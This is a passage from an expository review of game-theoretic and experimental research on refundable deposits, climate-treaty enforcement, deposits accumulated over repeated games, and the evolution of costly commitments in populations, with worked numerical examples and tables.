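Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, tested deposits under less favourable conditions. In some cases players did not know how much the public good would benefit them, and in others the deposit was smaller than the gain from breaking the agreement. The agreements remained highly effective when benefits were uncertain. From their results, Cherry and McEvoy suggest that even a deposit too small to deter cheating helps people coordinate.

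Theory would predict the result on uncertainty if players care about averages. Suppose that in the five-player example each unit returns either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances, and that players find out which only after they have contributed. The average return is still 0.4, so the deposit still has to exceed 6. But if players find out before they contribute, a deposit of 7 is too small when the return is 0.2, because breaking the agreement then saves 8. A careful designer would set the deposit for the lowest return that players might learn of before contributing.

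Small deposits are harder to explain. With a deposit of 5, a player whose four partners all contribute ends up with 30 by contributing and 31 by giving nothing. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying the deposit serves as a coordination device. This cannot work on purely selfish players, because they gain 1 by breaking the agreement whatever they expect of the others. But people who want to contribute as long as others do may give up 1 to avoid cheating four partners who cooperate, though not to be the only contributor. Seeing everyone pay the deposit could reassure them that the others will contribute too.

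Feld and Tyran (2005) provide some support for this in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent*. They compared a fine too small to deter free riding with a large fine and with no fine. The small fine did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the group had voted for it. Voting for the fine led people to expect cooperation, and people tended to comply if they expected many others to.

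Paying a deposit is only limited evidence of good intentions, though, because someone who plans to cheat also wants the agreement to take effect and will pay 5 to end up with 31 instead of 20. Small deposits could also work without changing anyone's expectations. A deposit of 5 reduces the gain from cheating from 6 to 1, and many people may keep a promise when they would gain so little by breaking it. To separate these explanations, experimenters could impose the same small deposit on some groups and let others choose it, as Feld and Tyran did with fines.

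Bracht and Feltovich did something similar in a trust game, where one player sends money, the experimenters multiply it, and the receiver decides whether to share it. The receiver could put money into escrow and would lose it by keeping everything. Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič (2009), in *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?*, report that the effect depended more on how much money was in escrow than on whether the receiver or the experimenters had chosen the amount. This does not contradict Feld and Tyran, because the receiver in a trust game moves last and doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so expectations matter less than in a group where everyone contributes at once. Coordination is therefore a plausible explanation for groups, but anyone who can ask for a deposit large enough to deter cheating should do so.

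In their own experiment, Servátka and colleagues tested a deposit with no enforcer. Both players started with $10, and receivers could first give their whole $10 to the sender, who kept it whatever happened. Of 34 receivers, 26 did so. Senders who got this money sent $7.31 on average, compared with $4.73 among senders who had started with $20. But receivers who had paid did not return significantly more than other receivers. They earned $18.00 on average, compared with $21.80 for receivers in the ordinary game, although that difference could be due to chance. The payment won them some trust but gave them no incentive to return more, since doing so would not get their $10 back.

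### Deposits for climate treaties

Researchers have proposed deposits for climate treaties because states cannot easily fine one another. In *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) point out that the Kyoto Protocol's penalties were not legally binding and that nobody punished countries for failing to apply them, so a country could refuse to comply.

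Under one proposal for a climate treaty, each country deposits a significant sum when it ratifies the treaty and adds to it every year until the period in which it must limit its emissions. *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014) adds that an international secretariat would manage the money. At the end of that period, countries that have met their targets get everything back with interest, and the others lose some or all of their deposits. Hovi and colleagues recommend that each country's deposit be at least as large as the cost of its emission cuts.

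For example, a country whose cuts cost $50 billion might deposit $10 billion a year for five years. This is more than the deposit condition requires. If the country gets back a tenth of what it spends on cuts through reduced climate damage, a deposit just above $45 billion would be enough. But if the deposit covers the full cost, nobody needs to estimate how much each country benefits, a figure that countries would have good reason to dispute.

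The country in this example needs $100 billion, half for the cuts and half for the deposit. Interest on the deposit reduces the cost of waiting for the refund but may not cover it. If the country borrows at 5% and the secretariat pays 3%, a $50 billion deposit costs the country $1 billion a year even if it makes the promised cuts. Poor countries borrow at higher rates than rich ones, so the same terms would cost them more.

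A deposit would also do nothing about countries that never join. Amundsen and colleagues list ways countries avoided effort under Kyoto. The United States did not ratify it, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew without penalty. A deposit could have made withdrawal expensive for Canada if the treaty had counted withdrawal as a breach, but the United States would have had no deposit to lose. McEvoy therefore examined partial participation in a model of deposits for treaties, along with imperfect monitoring, uncertainty and countries' concern for their reputations.

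Jon Hovi, who led the research that Amundsen and colleagues describe, doubted that states would accept such a system. UN climate negotiations work by consensus, so countries that dislike enforcement can block it. Some expect to lose their deposits, and others object on principle. In 2014, Hovi said that China opposed international intervention in domestic affairs and would not accept even international monitoring of its emissions, which would be needed to decide who gets a refund. The United States tended to favour strong enforcement because it usually complied with the treaties it joined and wanted assurance that others would too.

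*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, published in *International Environmental Agreements*, finds the same division. It argues that countries confident of meeting their targets can gain from enforcement, since it affects only the behaviour of others, while countries that doubt they can comply can only lose. Negotiators can avoid the disagreement by setting targets that everyone is sure of meeting, but such an easy agreement achieves little.

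The article suggests that a group of willing countries should adopt strong enforcement first and bring in the reluctant ones later, perhaps by restricting trade with them. The experiments give a reason to take the second step seriously, because an agreement among only the willing is partial, and partial agreements did badly when players could stay out without penalty. Trade restrictions would make staying out less attractive, as punishing outsiders did in the experiment by Aakre and colleagues. But they are harder to justify than a deposit, because they apply to countries that have not agreed to anything.

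### From students to states

Economists have often assumed that states will behave like people in public goods experiments. *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice* questions that assumption and cites Nicholas Stern's report on climate change as a prominent example of it. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were special, with small groups, identical players and perfect enforcement, but believe their basic findings would hold in more complex settings.

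The comparisons between rules are more likely to carry over to governments than the success rates are. The gain from staying out of a partial agreement comes from the payoffs, and a government can work it out as well as a student can. The 88% figure depends on ten people who had equal stakes, took a minute to decide and earned about $23 for the whole session. If the Hamburg students chose independently, each had about an 87% chance of joining under the strictest rule. Twenty countries that each had the same chance, and also chose independently, would all join only about 6% of the time. States do have advantages that the students lacked, such as being able to talk for years before they decide. McEvoy and colleagues did not let their students communicate at all.

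The experimenters also fixed the participation rule, the payment and the penalty in advance, so the students could only accept or refuse, and those who refused lost the gain from cooperating. States have to agree on these terms themselves, and a rule that requires everyone to join gives each of them a veto. A government that knows the treaty cannot start without it can hold out for a smaller deposit or an easier target. Requiring only the largest emitters to join would reduce the number of vetoes, but the countries that kept one would be those with the most bargaining power.

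## Deposits built up over a repeated game

People who deal with each other repeatedly have an incentive to cooperate that they lack in a single round, because anyone they cheat today can refuse to cooperate tomorrow. That incentive can disappear if both sides know when their dealings will end. Salizzoni and colleagues restore the incentive to cooperate by having players build up a deposit in small payments during the game, much as countries would under the climate proposal with yearly payments.

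### Why cooperation unravels

Suppose two people play the running game for ten rounds and both know that the tenth is the last. In round ten, nothing they do can affect a later round, so each does best to defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that their choices now won't change what happens in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on, back to round one. Each player ends up with 0, although ten rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 10. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it gives the same answer for a thousand rounds as for ten.

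An endless game has no last round from which the reasoning could start. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 2 at once and 0 afterwards, so cooperating is better if γ is above 1/2. For other payoffs the condition is

γ > (T − R)/(T − P).

The folk theorem extends this to other games. If players are patient enough, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the single-round equilibrium would.

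Backward induction rules out cooperation only if a single round has just one equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. If a round has several equilibria, players can cooperate for most of the game and threaten to play a bad equilibrium at the end if anyone cheats.

Real players don't follow backward induction closely. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed more than half a century of experiments and ran a new one. Backward induction suggests that people will cooperate less as they gain experience, but they describe the evidence on this as inconclusive. They also found that the details of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, which should not happen if everyone reasons backwards from the end. But Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining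 cooperation in dynamic games*, note that players in experiments will give up some gains early on to keep cooperation going but typically won't do so towards the end. Outside enforcement therefore has most to add in the last few rounds.

### Paying in round by round

In the scheme that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, the players choose their actions simultaneously in each round. They then see what everyone did and receive their payoffs. Finally, each player decides whether to pay the intermediary that round's scheduled deposit, and everyone sees who has paid. After the last round, the intermediary refunds the deposits by a rule it announced before the game.

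If everyone has followed the plan, each player receives the promised refund. The first player to deviate, whether by defecting or by failing to pay a deposit, gets nothing back. The other players get back what they have paid in, up to the promised refund. Nobody gets back more than they paid in, so the intermediary needs no money of its own and transfers none between players. After a deviation, the players stop paying deposits and switch to whichever single-round equilibrium is worst for the player who deviated. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect for the rest of the game.

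Take a prisoner's dilemma of two rounds in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6, a lone defector gets 1 and mutual defection pays 0, with γ = 0.9. The schedule asks for one deposit of 0.4, after round one. A player whose partner follows the plan can do the following:

| | Round 1 | Round 2, valued at 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and pay, then cooperate | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4) | 1.1 |
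| Cooperate and pay, then defect | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.9 × 1 | 1.1 |
| Defect at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate but refuse to pay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

No deviation gives more than 1.1, so following the plan is an equilibrium. The first two rows tie because 0.4 is the smallest deposit that works, and a slightly larger one would break the tie. Two rounds of cooperation without a deposit would be worth 1.14, so the deposit costs each player 0.04, because the 0.4 they hand over is worth only 0.36 when they get it back one round later.

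The last round determines the smallest possible stake. A player who cooperates in it gets R plus the refund, and a player who defects gets T and no refund. The refund must therefore be at least T − R, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 here and 1 in the running game. This minimum doesn't depend on how patient the players are or how long they play. Salizzoni and colleagues give a more general lower bound for other games. For each round, they calculate how much a player would gain by deviating if there were no deposits, and how large a refund at the end of the game would offset that gain. The actual refund must be at least the largest of these refunds.

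The scheme adds a cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove the old one. If both players expect defection and no deposits, neither gains by acting differently. The refund rule also has a gap. If both players defect in the same round, it counts only the one listed first as the first to deviate and refunds the other. A player who is second on the list and expects the first to defect can defect too without losing the deposit. With the single-round deposit, keeping the agreement was the best choice whatever the others did. The intermediary could close the gap by refusing refunds to everyone who deviates in the first round in which anyone does. The cooperative equilibrium would survive this change, because it depends only on what a player gains by deviating alone.

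### The theorem

The main result concerns any plan that says what every player should do in each round of an endless game. For a given player, let r_t be the payoff from the plan in round t, q_t the most the player could get in that round by choosing a different action, and p their payoff in the single-round equilibrium that is worst for them. Suppose there is some margin h above zero such that, in every round t,

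r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … ≥ max(r_t, q_t) + γp + γ²p + … + h.

The left side is the value of following the plan from round t onwards. The right side is the value of the best deviation, followed by punishment forever, plus the margin. The larger of r_t and q_t appears because a player might choose the planned action but refuse to pay the deposit. If this condition holds for every player, there is a number L* such that every game of L ≥ L* rounds has a schedule of deposits and refunds under which everyone following the first L rounds of the plan and paying every deposit is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

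Together with the folk theorem, this means that if players are patient enough and the game is long enough, they can get as close as they like to any achievable average payoffs that give each of them more than their worst single-round equilibrium. Salizzoni and colleagues conclude that cooperation fails in games with a known end because players lack a way to carry incentives from one round to another, not because the future is too short.

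The proof relies on the fact that deposits can add up without limit while their present value stays bounded. A player who pays d after every round makes payments with a present value of at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ), however long the game lasts, but after L rounds the intermediary holds Ld. With γ = 0.9, deposits of 0.01 have a total present value of at most 0.1, yet after 40 rounds they add up to the stake of 0.4 that the last round requires. In the early rounds the refund is too distant to matter much, but the prospect of many more rounds of cooperation is enough to deter defection. The refund is needed as a deterrent only near the end, when it is close enough to be worth almost its full value.

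Equal deposits make the proof simple but are a poor way to run the scheme. For the running game with γ = 0.9, the proof's formulas give an L* of 815 rounds, whereas a better schedule needs only three.

### The cheapest schedule

Finding that schedule is a linear program, the problem of making a weighted sum as small as possible subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly. Since each player gets back only their own money, each has a separate program, which minimises the cost

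(1 − γ^(L−1))d₁ + (γ − γ^(L−1))d₂ + … + (γ^(L−2) − γ^(L−1))d_(L−1),

where d_t is the deposit after round t. The weight on each deposit is the value that a unit of money loses while the intermediary holds it. There are three kinds of condition. In every round, following the plan must be at least as good as the best deviation, the deposits must cover the refund, and no deposit may exceed what the player earned in that round.

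The weights shrink from one round to the next, so the cheapest schedule delays payment for as long as the conditions allow. A deposit after the final round would cost nothing, but it couldn't affect play because the players would have no choices left.

Players can't always leave everything until the second-to-last round, because a large deposit can itself provoke a defection. In the running game with three rounds and γ = 0.9, the stake must reach 1. Suppose the schedule asks for all of it after round two. A player in round two can then cooperate, pay and collect the refund, which is worth 1 − 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, or defect immediately for 2. The most a player will pay at that point is 0.8, so the other 0.2 has to come after round one. The table compares this schedule with three others:

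| Schedule | After round 1 | After round 2 | Cost in present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation better by at least 0.2 in every round | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| No deposit above 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Everything after round 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.19 |

The safety margin in the second row protects cooperation if someone has misjudged the payoffs or the partner occasionally makes a mistake. It raises the stake to 1.2 and brings payment forward, because a larger refund has to build up without making it too tempting to skip the later deposits. Salizzoni and colleagues think a treaty should accept this extra cost, since the main danger is that a country withdraws early. Capping payments also moves them earlier. A cap below 0.5 would require at least four rounds, because two deposits could no longer add up to 1. If the intermediary charged a fee of 0.1, each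 player would have to pay in 1.1 to get back 1, and would pay the extra 0.1 after round one.

The same calculation gives the shortest game in which the scheme works. When mutual defection pays 0, the most a player will add after any round is R − (1 − γ)T, and these payments must add up to T − R before the last round. In the game where cooperation pays 0.6 and lone defection pays 1, the results are:

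| γ | Most a player will pay per round | Fewest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0 | never works |

Salizzoni and colleagues computed the minimum number of rounds for the whole range of payoffs and discount factors, and marked where several prisoner's dilemmas from earlier research fall in that range. Two or three rounds were enough for most of them. Players need a long game only if their patience is close to the minimum that an endless game would require.

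For patient players, the cheapest schedule looks much like the single-round deposit. In a ten-round version of the 0.6 game with γ = 0.9, each player deposits the whole 0.4 just before the last round. This costs 0.017 in present value, compared with 0.245 for paying the same sum after round one. Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025), in *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions*, observe that business partners often follow a similar order, beginning with loose arrangements and signing a binding contract later. In their model, which also has a fixed end, this order makes cooperation last longer and possible in more situations.

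If a deposit earns interest at the same rate as the players discount the future, they lose nothing by paying it early. Eswaran and Lewis (1983) assumed this in *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding*, where each player posts a single bond at the start. The bond must still grow to T − R by the last round, so its initial size is γ^(L−1)(T − R). In the running game with γ = 0.9, this is 0.39 for ten rounds and less than 0.006 for fifty. Salizzoni and colleagues make the less favourable assumption that deposits earn no interest. They mention government bonds as possible collateral for treaties, which would bring the cost closer to Eswaran and Lewis's case. The players in the 1983 model are firms colluding against the market, so a successful bond would harm their customers.

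### Withholding payoffs instead

An intermediary could also hold back part of what players earn before they receive it. Parilina and Zaccour (2024), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games played over event trees*, designed schemes of this kind for games in which chance decides what happens next and can end the game early. Their 2021 paper covers games without chance and works through a prisoner's dilemma of four rounds. Mutual cooperation pays 10, a lone defector gets 15, mutual defection pays 4, and γ is 0.9. The intermediary can save as much as possible until the end or save only what it needs. The bottom row gives the cheapest schedule of voluntary deposits for the same game:

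| What a player has after each round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding as much as possible | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 28.2 |
| Withholding as little as possible | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Deposits without interest | 10 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 15 |

The last two rows are almost the same. In both, a player must receive 15 in the final round, because defecting would bring that much, and the additional 5 has to come from earlier rounds. Parilina and Zaccour assume that savings earn interest, so the 4.5 withheld in round three grows to 5 and the players lose nothing overall. Without interest, a player must deposit the full 5 and loses about 0.41 in present value.

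The larger difference is who controls the money. Under the withholding scheme, every payoff passes through the intermediary, which players must agree to before they start. With deposits, players receive their payoffs first and can refuse to pay at any point, though the scheme gives them a reason to keep paying. Deposits also work when no intermediary could intercept the payoffs, as with cleaner air, as long as the players have other money to pay with. The two approaches also differ in purpose. Parilina and Zaccour look for a way to sustain the plan with the highest total payoff, while Salizzoni and colleagues work out the full range of plans that deposits can sustain.

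Parilina and Zaccour's minimum lengths follow a similar pattern. In their example, two rounds are enough if γ is at least 0.83, and three if it is at least 0.54. When they changed the payoffs to 12 for mutual cooperation, 15 for a lone defector and 11 for mutual defection, no scheme worked in fewer than five rounds. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player only 1 more per round than mutual defection. The intermediary can withhold no more than that each round, and it needs an extra 3 for the final payment.

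### Punishments that hurt less

The punishment used in the theorem harms everyone. For example, if one country broke a climate agreement, all the others would stop cutting emissions for the rest of the game. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore tried a milder response in a public goods game with 8 players, 10 rounds and γ = 0.95. After one player defects, k of the other seven keep contributing, and deposits give them a reason to. The defector contributes nothing for the rest of the game but still benefits from what those k players contribute.

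Suppose the group's contributions are multiplied by 4 and shared equally. Full cooperation then gives each player 3 per round, and a player who stops contributing gains an extra 0.5 in that round. If everyone else stops as well, the defector gets 0 in later rounds. If four of the others continue, the defector gets 2 per round, and the group as a whole keeps a gain of 12 instead of losing all 24. The defector loses less in this case, and Salizzoni and colleagues find that the final refund must be larger the more players continue to cooperate. It can be smaller when contributions produce more. If six of the others continued, however, the defector would still get 3 per round, as much as under full cooperation, and nothing would deter a defection in round one, before anyone had paid a deposit.

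Forgiving defection can also require a longer game. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2025), in *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma*, compared permanent defection with a limited punishment, after which players may return to cooperation if enough rounds remain. In their game, players get 7 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10. With permanent defection, withholding payoffs sustained cooperation in a game of only two rounds. With the limited punishment, the game had to last six rounds if players did not discount later payoffs, and five if γ was 0.8. A designer who expects honest mistakes may still prefer the limited punishment, because under permanent defection a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

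Plans can also treat players differently from round to round. In another of Salizzoni and colleagues' examples, three players take turns using a resource that is worth most when only one of them uses it. Near the end, a player with no turns left is tempted to use it anyway. Deposits prevent this at a negligible cost to two of the players and none to the third, who needs no refund. With more players, each waits longer between turns and is tempted more often, so the stake has to be larger. Salizzoni and colleagues also argue that deposits would work for a shared stock, such as a fishery, that shrinks or recovers depending on how much people take. They sketch how the proof would extend to this case and leave a general version as a conjecture.

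### When built-up deposits fail

Deposits of this kind can't sustain cooperation that would fail even in an endless game. Players choose their first-round actions before they have paid anything, so they have no deposit to lose. Only the value of future cooperation can keep them from defecting, and the deposits slightly reduce that value because they tie up money. In the 0.6 game, players with γ = 0.4 or less will therefore defect in the first round, whatever the length of the game or the schedule of deposits.

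A deposit that players pay before they act doesn't have this weakness. The same impatient players could put down slightly more than 0.4 at the start of each round and get it back as soon as they had cooperated. But they would need the money before earning anything, a requirement that built-up deposits avoid.

The theorem also assumes that everyone sees every action and payment, knows the payoffs and discounts the future at the same rate. The first assumption is the most demanding. A mistaken observation could lead to an honest player's deposit being withheld, which does the most harm late in the game, when the stake is largest. Salizzoni and colleagues leave imperfect observation, and experiments on how people would behave under the scheme, to later work. Those experiments could test whether people will keep paying, since someone who would happily put down a single deposit might hesitate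 to make another payment after every round, even a small one.

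## When paying to arrange an agreement spreads in a population

The deposit schemes assume that somebody has already arranged an agreement. Arranging one takes money or effort. In *Evolution of Pairwise Commitment and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and colleagues give the example of a lawyer's fee for drawing up a contract. People who leave this expense to others can still benefit from the cooperation that follows, so those who pay it may die out. In their 2013 model, Han and colleagues worked out when players who pay for agreements can spread in a population that learns by copying.

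### Proposers and their rivals

Players meet in random pairs for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each follows one of five strategies:

- Proposers offer an agreement, pay ε to arrange it and cooperate if the partner accepts, and don't play otherwise.
- Plain cooperators accept any offer and always cooperate, but never propose.
- Plain defectors refuse every offer and defect whenever they play.
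- Cheats accept an offer and then defect, so they owe the proposer the compensation δ.
- Acceptors cooperate if someone else arranges an agreement and defect if nobody does.

When two proposers meet, only one of them has to pay, so each pays ε/2 on average. In the running game, the player named on the left earns these amounts:

| | Proposer | Plain cooperator | Plain defector | Cheat | Acceptor |
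|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε | 0 | δ − 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| **Plain cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Plain defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 2 − δ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Acceptor** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues left out players who propose an agreement and then defect, and cooperators who refuse offers, because other strategies in the table do better.

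Mutual cooperation pays b − c, the benefit minus the cost. Proposers are risk-dominant over acceptors, meaning that they earn more when the two are equally common, if

(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, which gives ε < (2/3)(b − c).

They are risk-dominant over cheats if

(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, which gives δ > c + (3/4)ε.

Han and colleagues report these two conditions. In the running game, the arrangement cost must stay below 2/3, and at ε = 0.4 the compensation must exceed 1.3. Plain defectors are easier to beat, since proposers refuse to play with them. Against them, the arrangement cost only has to be below 2(b − c), which is 2 in the running game.

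Acceptors are harder to beat because they earn more than proposers whenever the two meet. But two acceptors who meet have no agreement, so both defect and get 0, while two proposers cooperate.

Proposers can't eliminate plain cooperators, who earn slightly more because they never pay ε and can therefore replace proposers over time. Once nobody proposes, defectors of any kind can take over, and after that proposers can spread again. The population repeats this cycle indefinitely, and the thresholds determine what share of the time everyone proposes.

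### Who collects the compensation

Nobody in the model collects the compensation, yet it always reaches the proposer in full. Some outside power must therefore be able to take it from the cheat, and ε has to cover everything that this power costs. *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) extends the model to groups and explicitly assumes that an institution enforces the compensation. An earlier version of the model, in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012), left open where the penalty comes from. It could be a legal fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

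A court that charged the proposer 1 for each case would not change the result much. The compensation at ε = 0.4 would have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1.3.

A court's fixed costs are a bigger problem. When everyone is a proposer, nobody cheats, so the court has no cases to charge for. It must still be ready to act, or cheating would become profitable again. Its upkeep would have to be paid from ε.

### Why the arrangement cost matters more than the compensation

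For 100 players and β = 0.1, the formulas give the share of time in which everyone is a proposer. The first table varies the compensation and keeps ε at 0.4:

| Compensation δ | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time with everyone proposing** | 18% | 31% | 51% | 56% | 58% |

The second varies the arrangement cost and keeps δ at 4:

| Arrangement cost ε | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
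|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time with everyone proposing** | 78% | 68% | 56% | 31% | 16% |

Raising the compensation helps until it is high enough to deter cheats. Beyond that, even unlimited compensation would increase the 58% only to 59%. Compensation does not affect acceptors or plain cooperators, because they keep their agreements. But proposers pay the arrangement cost every time they make a deal. At ε = 1, acceptors are the most successful strategy. They make up the whole population 52% of the time, and nobody cooperates during that time.

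Proposers can deal with acceptors by asking their partners to pay half the cost and refusing to play with those who won't. Han and colleagues find that the limits then become ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4. In the running game, proposers can bear an arrangement cost of up to 2, three times the previous limit, and at ε = 0.4 the compensation only has to exceed 1.1. When agreements are almost free, asking for half does slightly worse than paying the whole cost because the request deters some partners.

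However, a strategy can spread even if it benefits its users only slightly. If arranging an agreement cost 1.8, two proposers who split the cost would each keep only 0.1 of the 1 they gain by cooperating. They would still earn more than defectors, who get 0, but most of the benefit would go to whoever arranges the agreements.

### Agreements compared with punishment

Peer punishers cooperate without making an agreement and pay ε to impose a fine of δ on a partner who defects. Han and Lenaerts show that punishers are risk-dominant over defectors if δ > 2c + ε. At ε = 0.4, punishers need a fine above 2.4, while proposers need compensation above 1.3.

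Much of this difference depends on who gets the money. Each unit of compensation takes 1 from the cheat and gives 1 to the proposer, so it changes the gap between them by 2. If the enforcer kept the money instead, proposers at ε = 0.4 would need a δ above 2.6, slightly more than punishers need.

Proposers also benefit from being able to walk away. In a population of plain defectors, a lone punisher earns −1.4 at ε = 0.4, however large the fine, while a lone proposer earns 0, so proposers can get started much more easily. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 4, the formulas predict that the population will consist entirely of proposers 56% of the time. If punishers replace proposers, the population consists entirely of punishers only 23% of the time. Han and colleagues found that when ε is about 0.05, punishers need a fine of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as proposers do.

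The ranking reverses when both the cost and the penalty are high. With ε = 1 and δ = 15, everyone is a punisher 62% of the time, but everyone is a proposer only 17% of the time. Acceptors do well against proposers at that cost, but they have no such advantage over punishers, who make no offers. An acceptor who meets a punisher defects and incurs the penalty.

Han and Lenaerts therefore tested a mixed strategy that proposes an agreement with probability q and otherwise relies on punishment. Proposing more often holds back cheats, and punishing more often holds back acceptors. They set ε = 0.75, just above the limit for proposers in the running game, and tried penalties of 5, 10 and 15. At each penalty, the mixed strategy was more common than either pure strategy for a wide range of q. The best q was lower for larger penalties, which make punishment more effective.

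The improvement was greatest when the arrangement cost was high and the penalty was large enough for punishment to work. In some of these cases, the mixed strategy was more than twice as common as the better of the two pure strategies.

Real people sometimes punish cooperators, but nobody in the model does, which favours punishment in the comparison. Agreements rule out such misdirected punishment because only those who accept and then defect have to pay, but a player who uses the mixed strategy gives up some of that protection. Han and Lenaerts leave the effect of misdirected punishment to later work.

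### Paying before the partner has answered

In the 2013 model, proposers pay only after the partner accepts, but in real negotiations people often spend time and money before they know whether the other side will agree. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues compared the two cases in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*. They also allowed strategies to coexist, whereas in the earlier calculations one strategy always takes over before another appears.

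Proposers and acceptors do coexist, because each does better when it is rare. An acceptor among proposers gets cooperation for free, while a proposer among acceptors is the only one who can get any cooperation at all. In the long run, the share of proposers is

1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2) if they pay after acceptance, and

1 − ε/(b − c) if they always pay in advance.

In the running game with ε = 0.25, this gives 86% proposers if they pay after acceptance and 75% if they pay in advance. The rest are acceptors, who defect when they meet each other. Such meetings make up about 2% of the total in the first case and 6% in the second.

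Removing the acceptors helped slightly when proposers paid after acceptance, because the whole population then consisted of proposers. When proposers paid in advance, removing the acceptors let plain defectors take over, so cooperation required the acceptors even though they were free riders.

A proposer who pays in advance loses ε on every refusal, so a lone proposer among plain defectors earns −0.25 and soon disappears. Acceptors behave exactly like defectors when nobody makes an offer, so they can enter such a population, and their numbers then rise and fall by chance. Once acceptors make up more than ε/(b − c) of the population, or 25% here, a proposer meets enough of them to earn more than the defectors.

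In the 2012 version of the model, proposers spread without acceptors even though they also paid in advance, and everyone was a proposer 77% of the time. But the arrangement cost was only 0.05 and there were only 100 players, so about five proposers were enough to make proposing worthwhile, and chance can easily produce that many. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues used populations of 1,000, in which new strategies started with ten players. At ε = 0.25, proposing without acceptors would be worthwhile only with about 250 proposers. Acceptors are therefore most useful when agreements are expensive to offer and the population is large.

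Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also found that removing acceptors generally increased cooperation in repeated games, where another round followed with probability 0.9. Proposers in these games paid only once for the whole relationship, so a refusal mattered less and they no longer needed acceptors to keep defectors out. When players could apologise for a defection by making a payment and continue the agreement, too small a payment allowed dishonest acceptors to take over by defecting and apologising every time.

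### When some members of a group refuse

With two players, a refusal leaves the proposer with nobody to cooperate with. In a larger group, the others could still go ahead, but outsiders would share the benefits. In their paper on groups, Han and colleagues compare proposers who call off the project unless everyone accepts with proposers who go ahead and pay extra to restrict what outsiders receive.

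Suppose five players can each contribute 1 to a project, and the total is multiplied by r = 3 and shared out. Three are proposers and two refuse. The agreement costs 0.25 to arrange, and for another 0.5 the proposers can limit each outsider to a quarter of a member's share. The proposers split these costs, and each player ends up with:

| Response | Each proposer | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Call off the project | 0 | 0 |
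| Go ahead without restrictions | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| Go ahead and restrict outsiders | 1.32 | 0.64 |

Proposers do better by going ahead without restrictions than by calling off the project, but the outsiders do better still, so others will copy the outsiders. Calling off the project removes the outsiders' advantage but also the project's whole benefit. The restriction leaves the proposers better off than the outsiders.

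In populations with these values and a compensation of 2, the whole population used the calling-off strategy 64% of the time. The figure was 70% for the strategy of restricting outsiders to a quarter of a member's share. When proposers could only reduce the share to half, restriction fell to 36% and plain defection rose to 50%. The condition that Han and colleagues derive implies that restriction is better than calling off the project here if it keeps outsiders below about a third of a member's share. If restriction costs more than about 3.3, calling off the project is better even when proposers could exclude outsiders completely.

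Restriction does better in larger groups because more proposers can split its cost, whereas requiring everyone to accept the agreement gives more people the chance to stop the project. When agreements are cheap to arrange, the calling-off strategy becomes less common as groups grow.

The model overstates the benefit of restriction for many public goods, because in it members gain whatever outsiders lose. That assumption is reasonable for a shared food supply. But if countries could somehow keep outsiders from enjoying cleaner air, their own air would be no cleaner. Members would then gain only from the pressure on outsiders to join, so they would have less reason to pay for the restriction.

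### How many must accept

Proposers can also settle for fewer members. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts let proposers differ in the number F of players, themselves included, who must accept before they go ahead. For a group of n players who each contribute c, proposers are risk-dominant over plain defectors if

ε < c(r + F − n − 1)/(1/F + 1/(F + 1) + … + 1/n).

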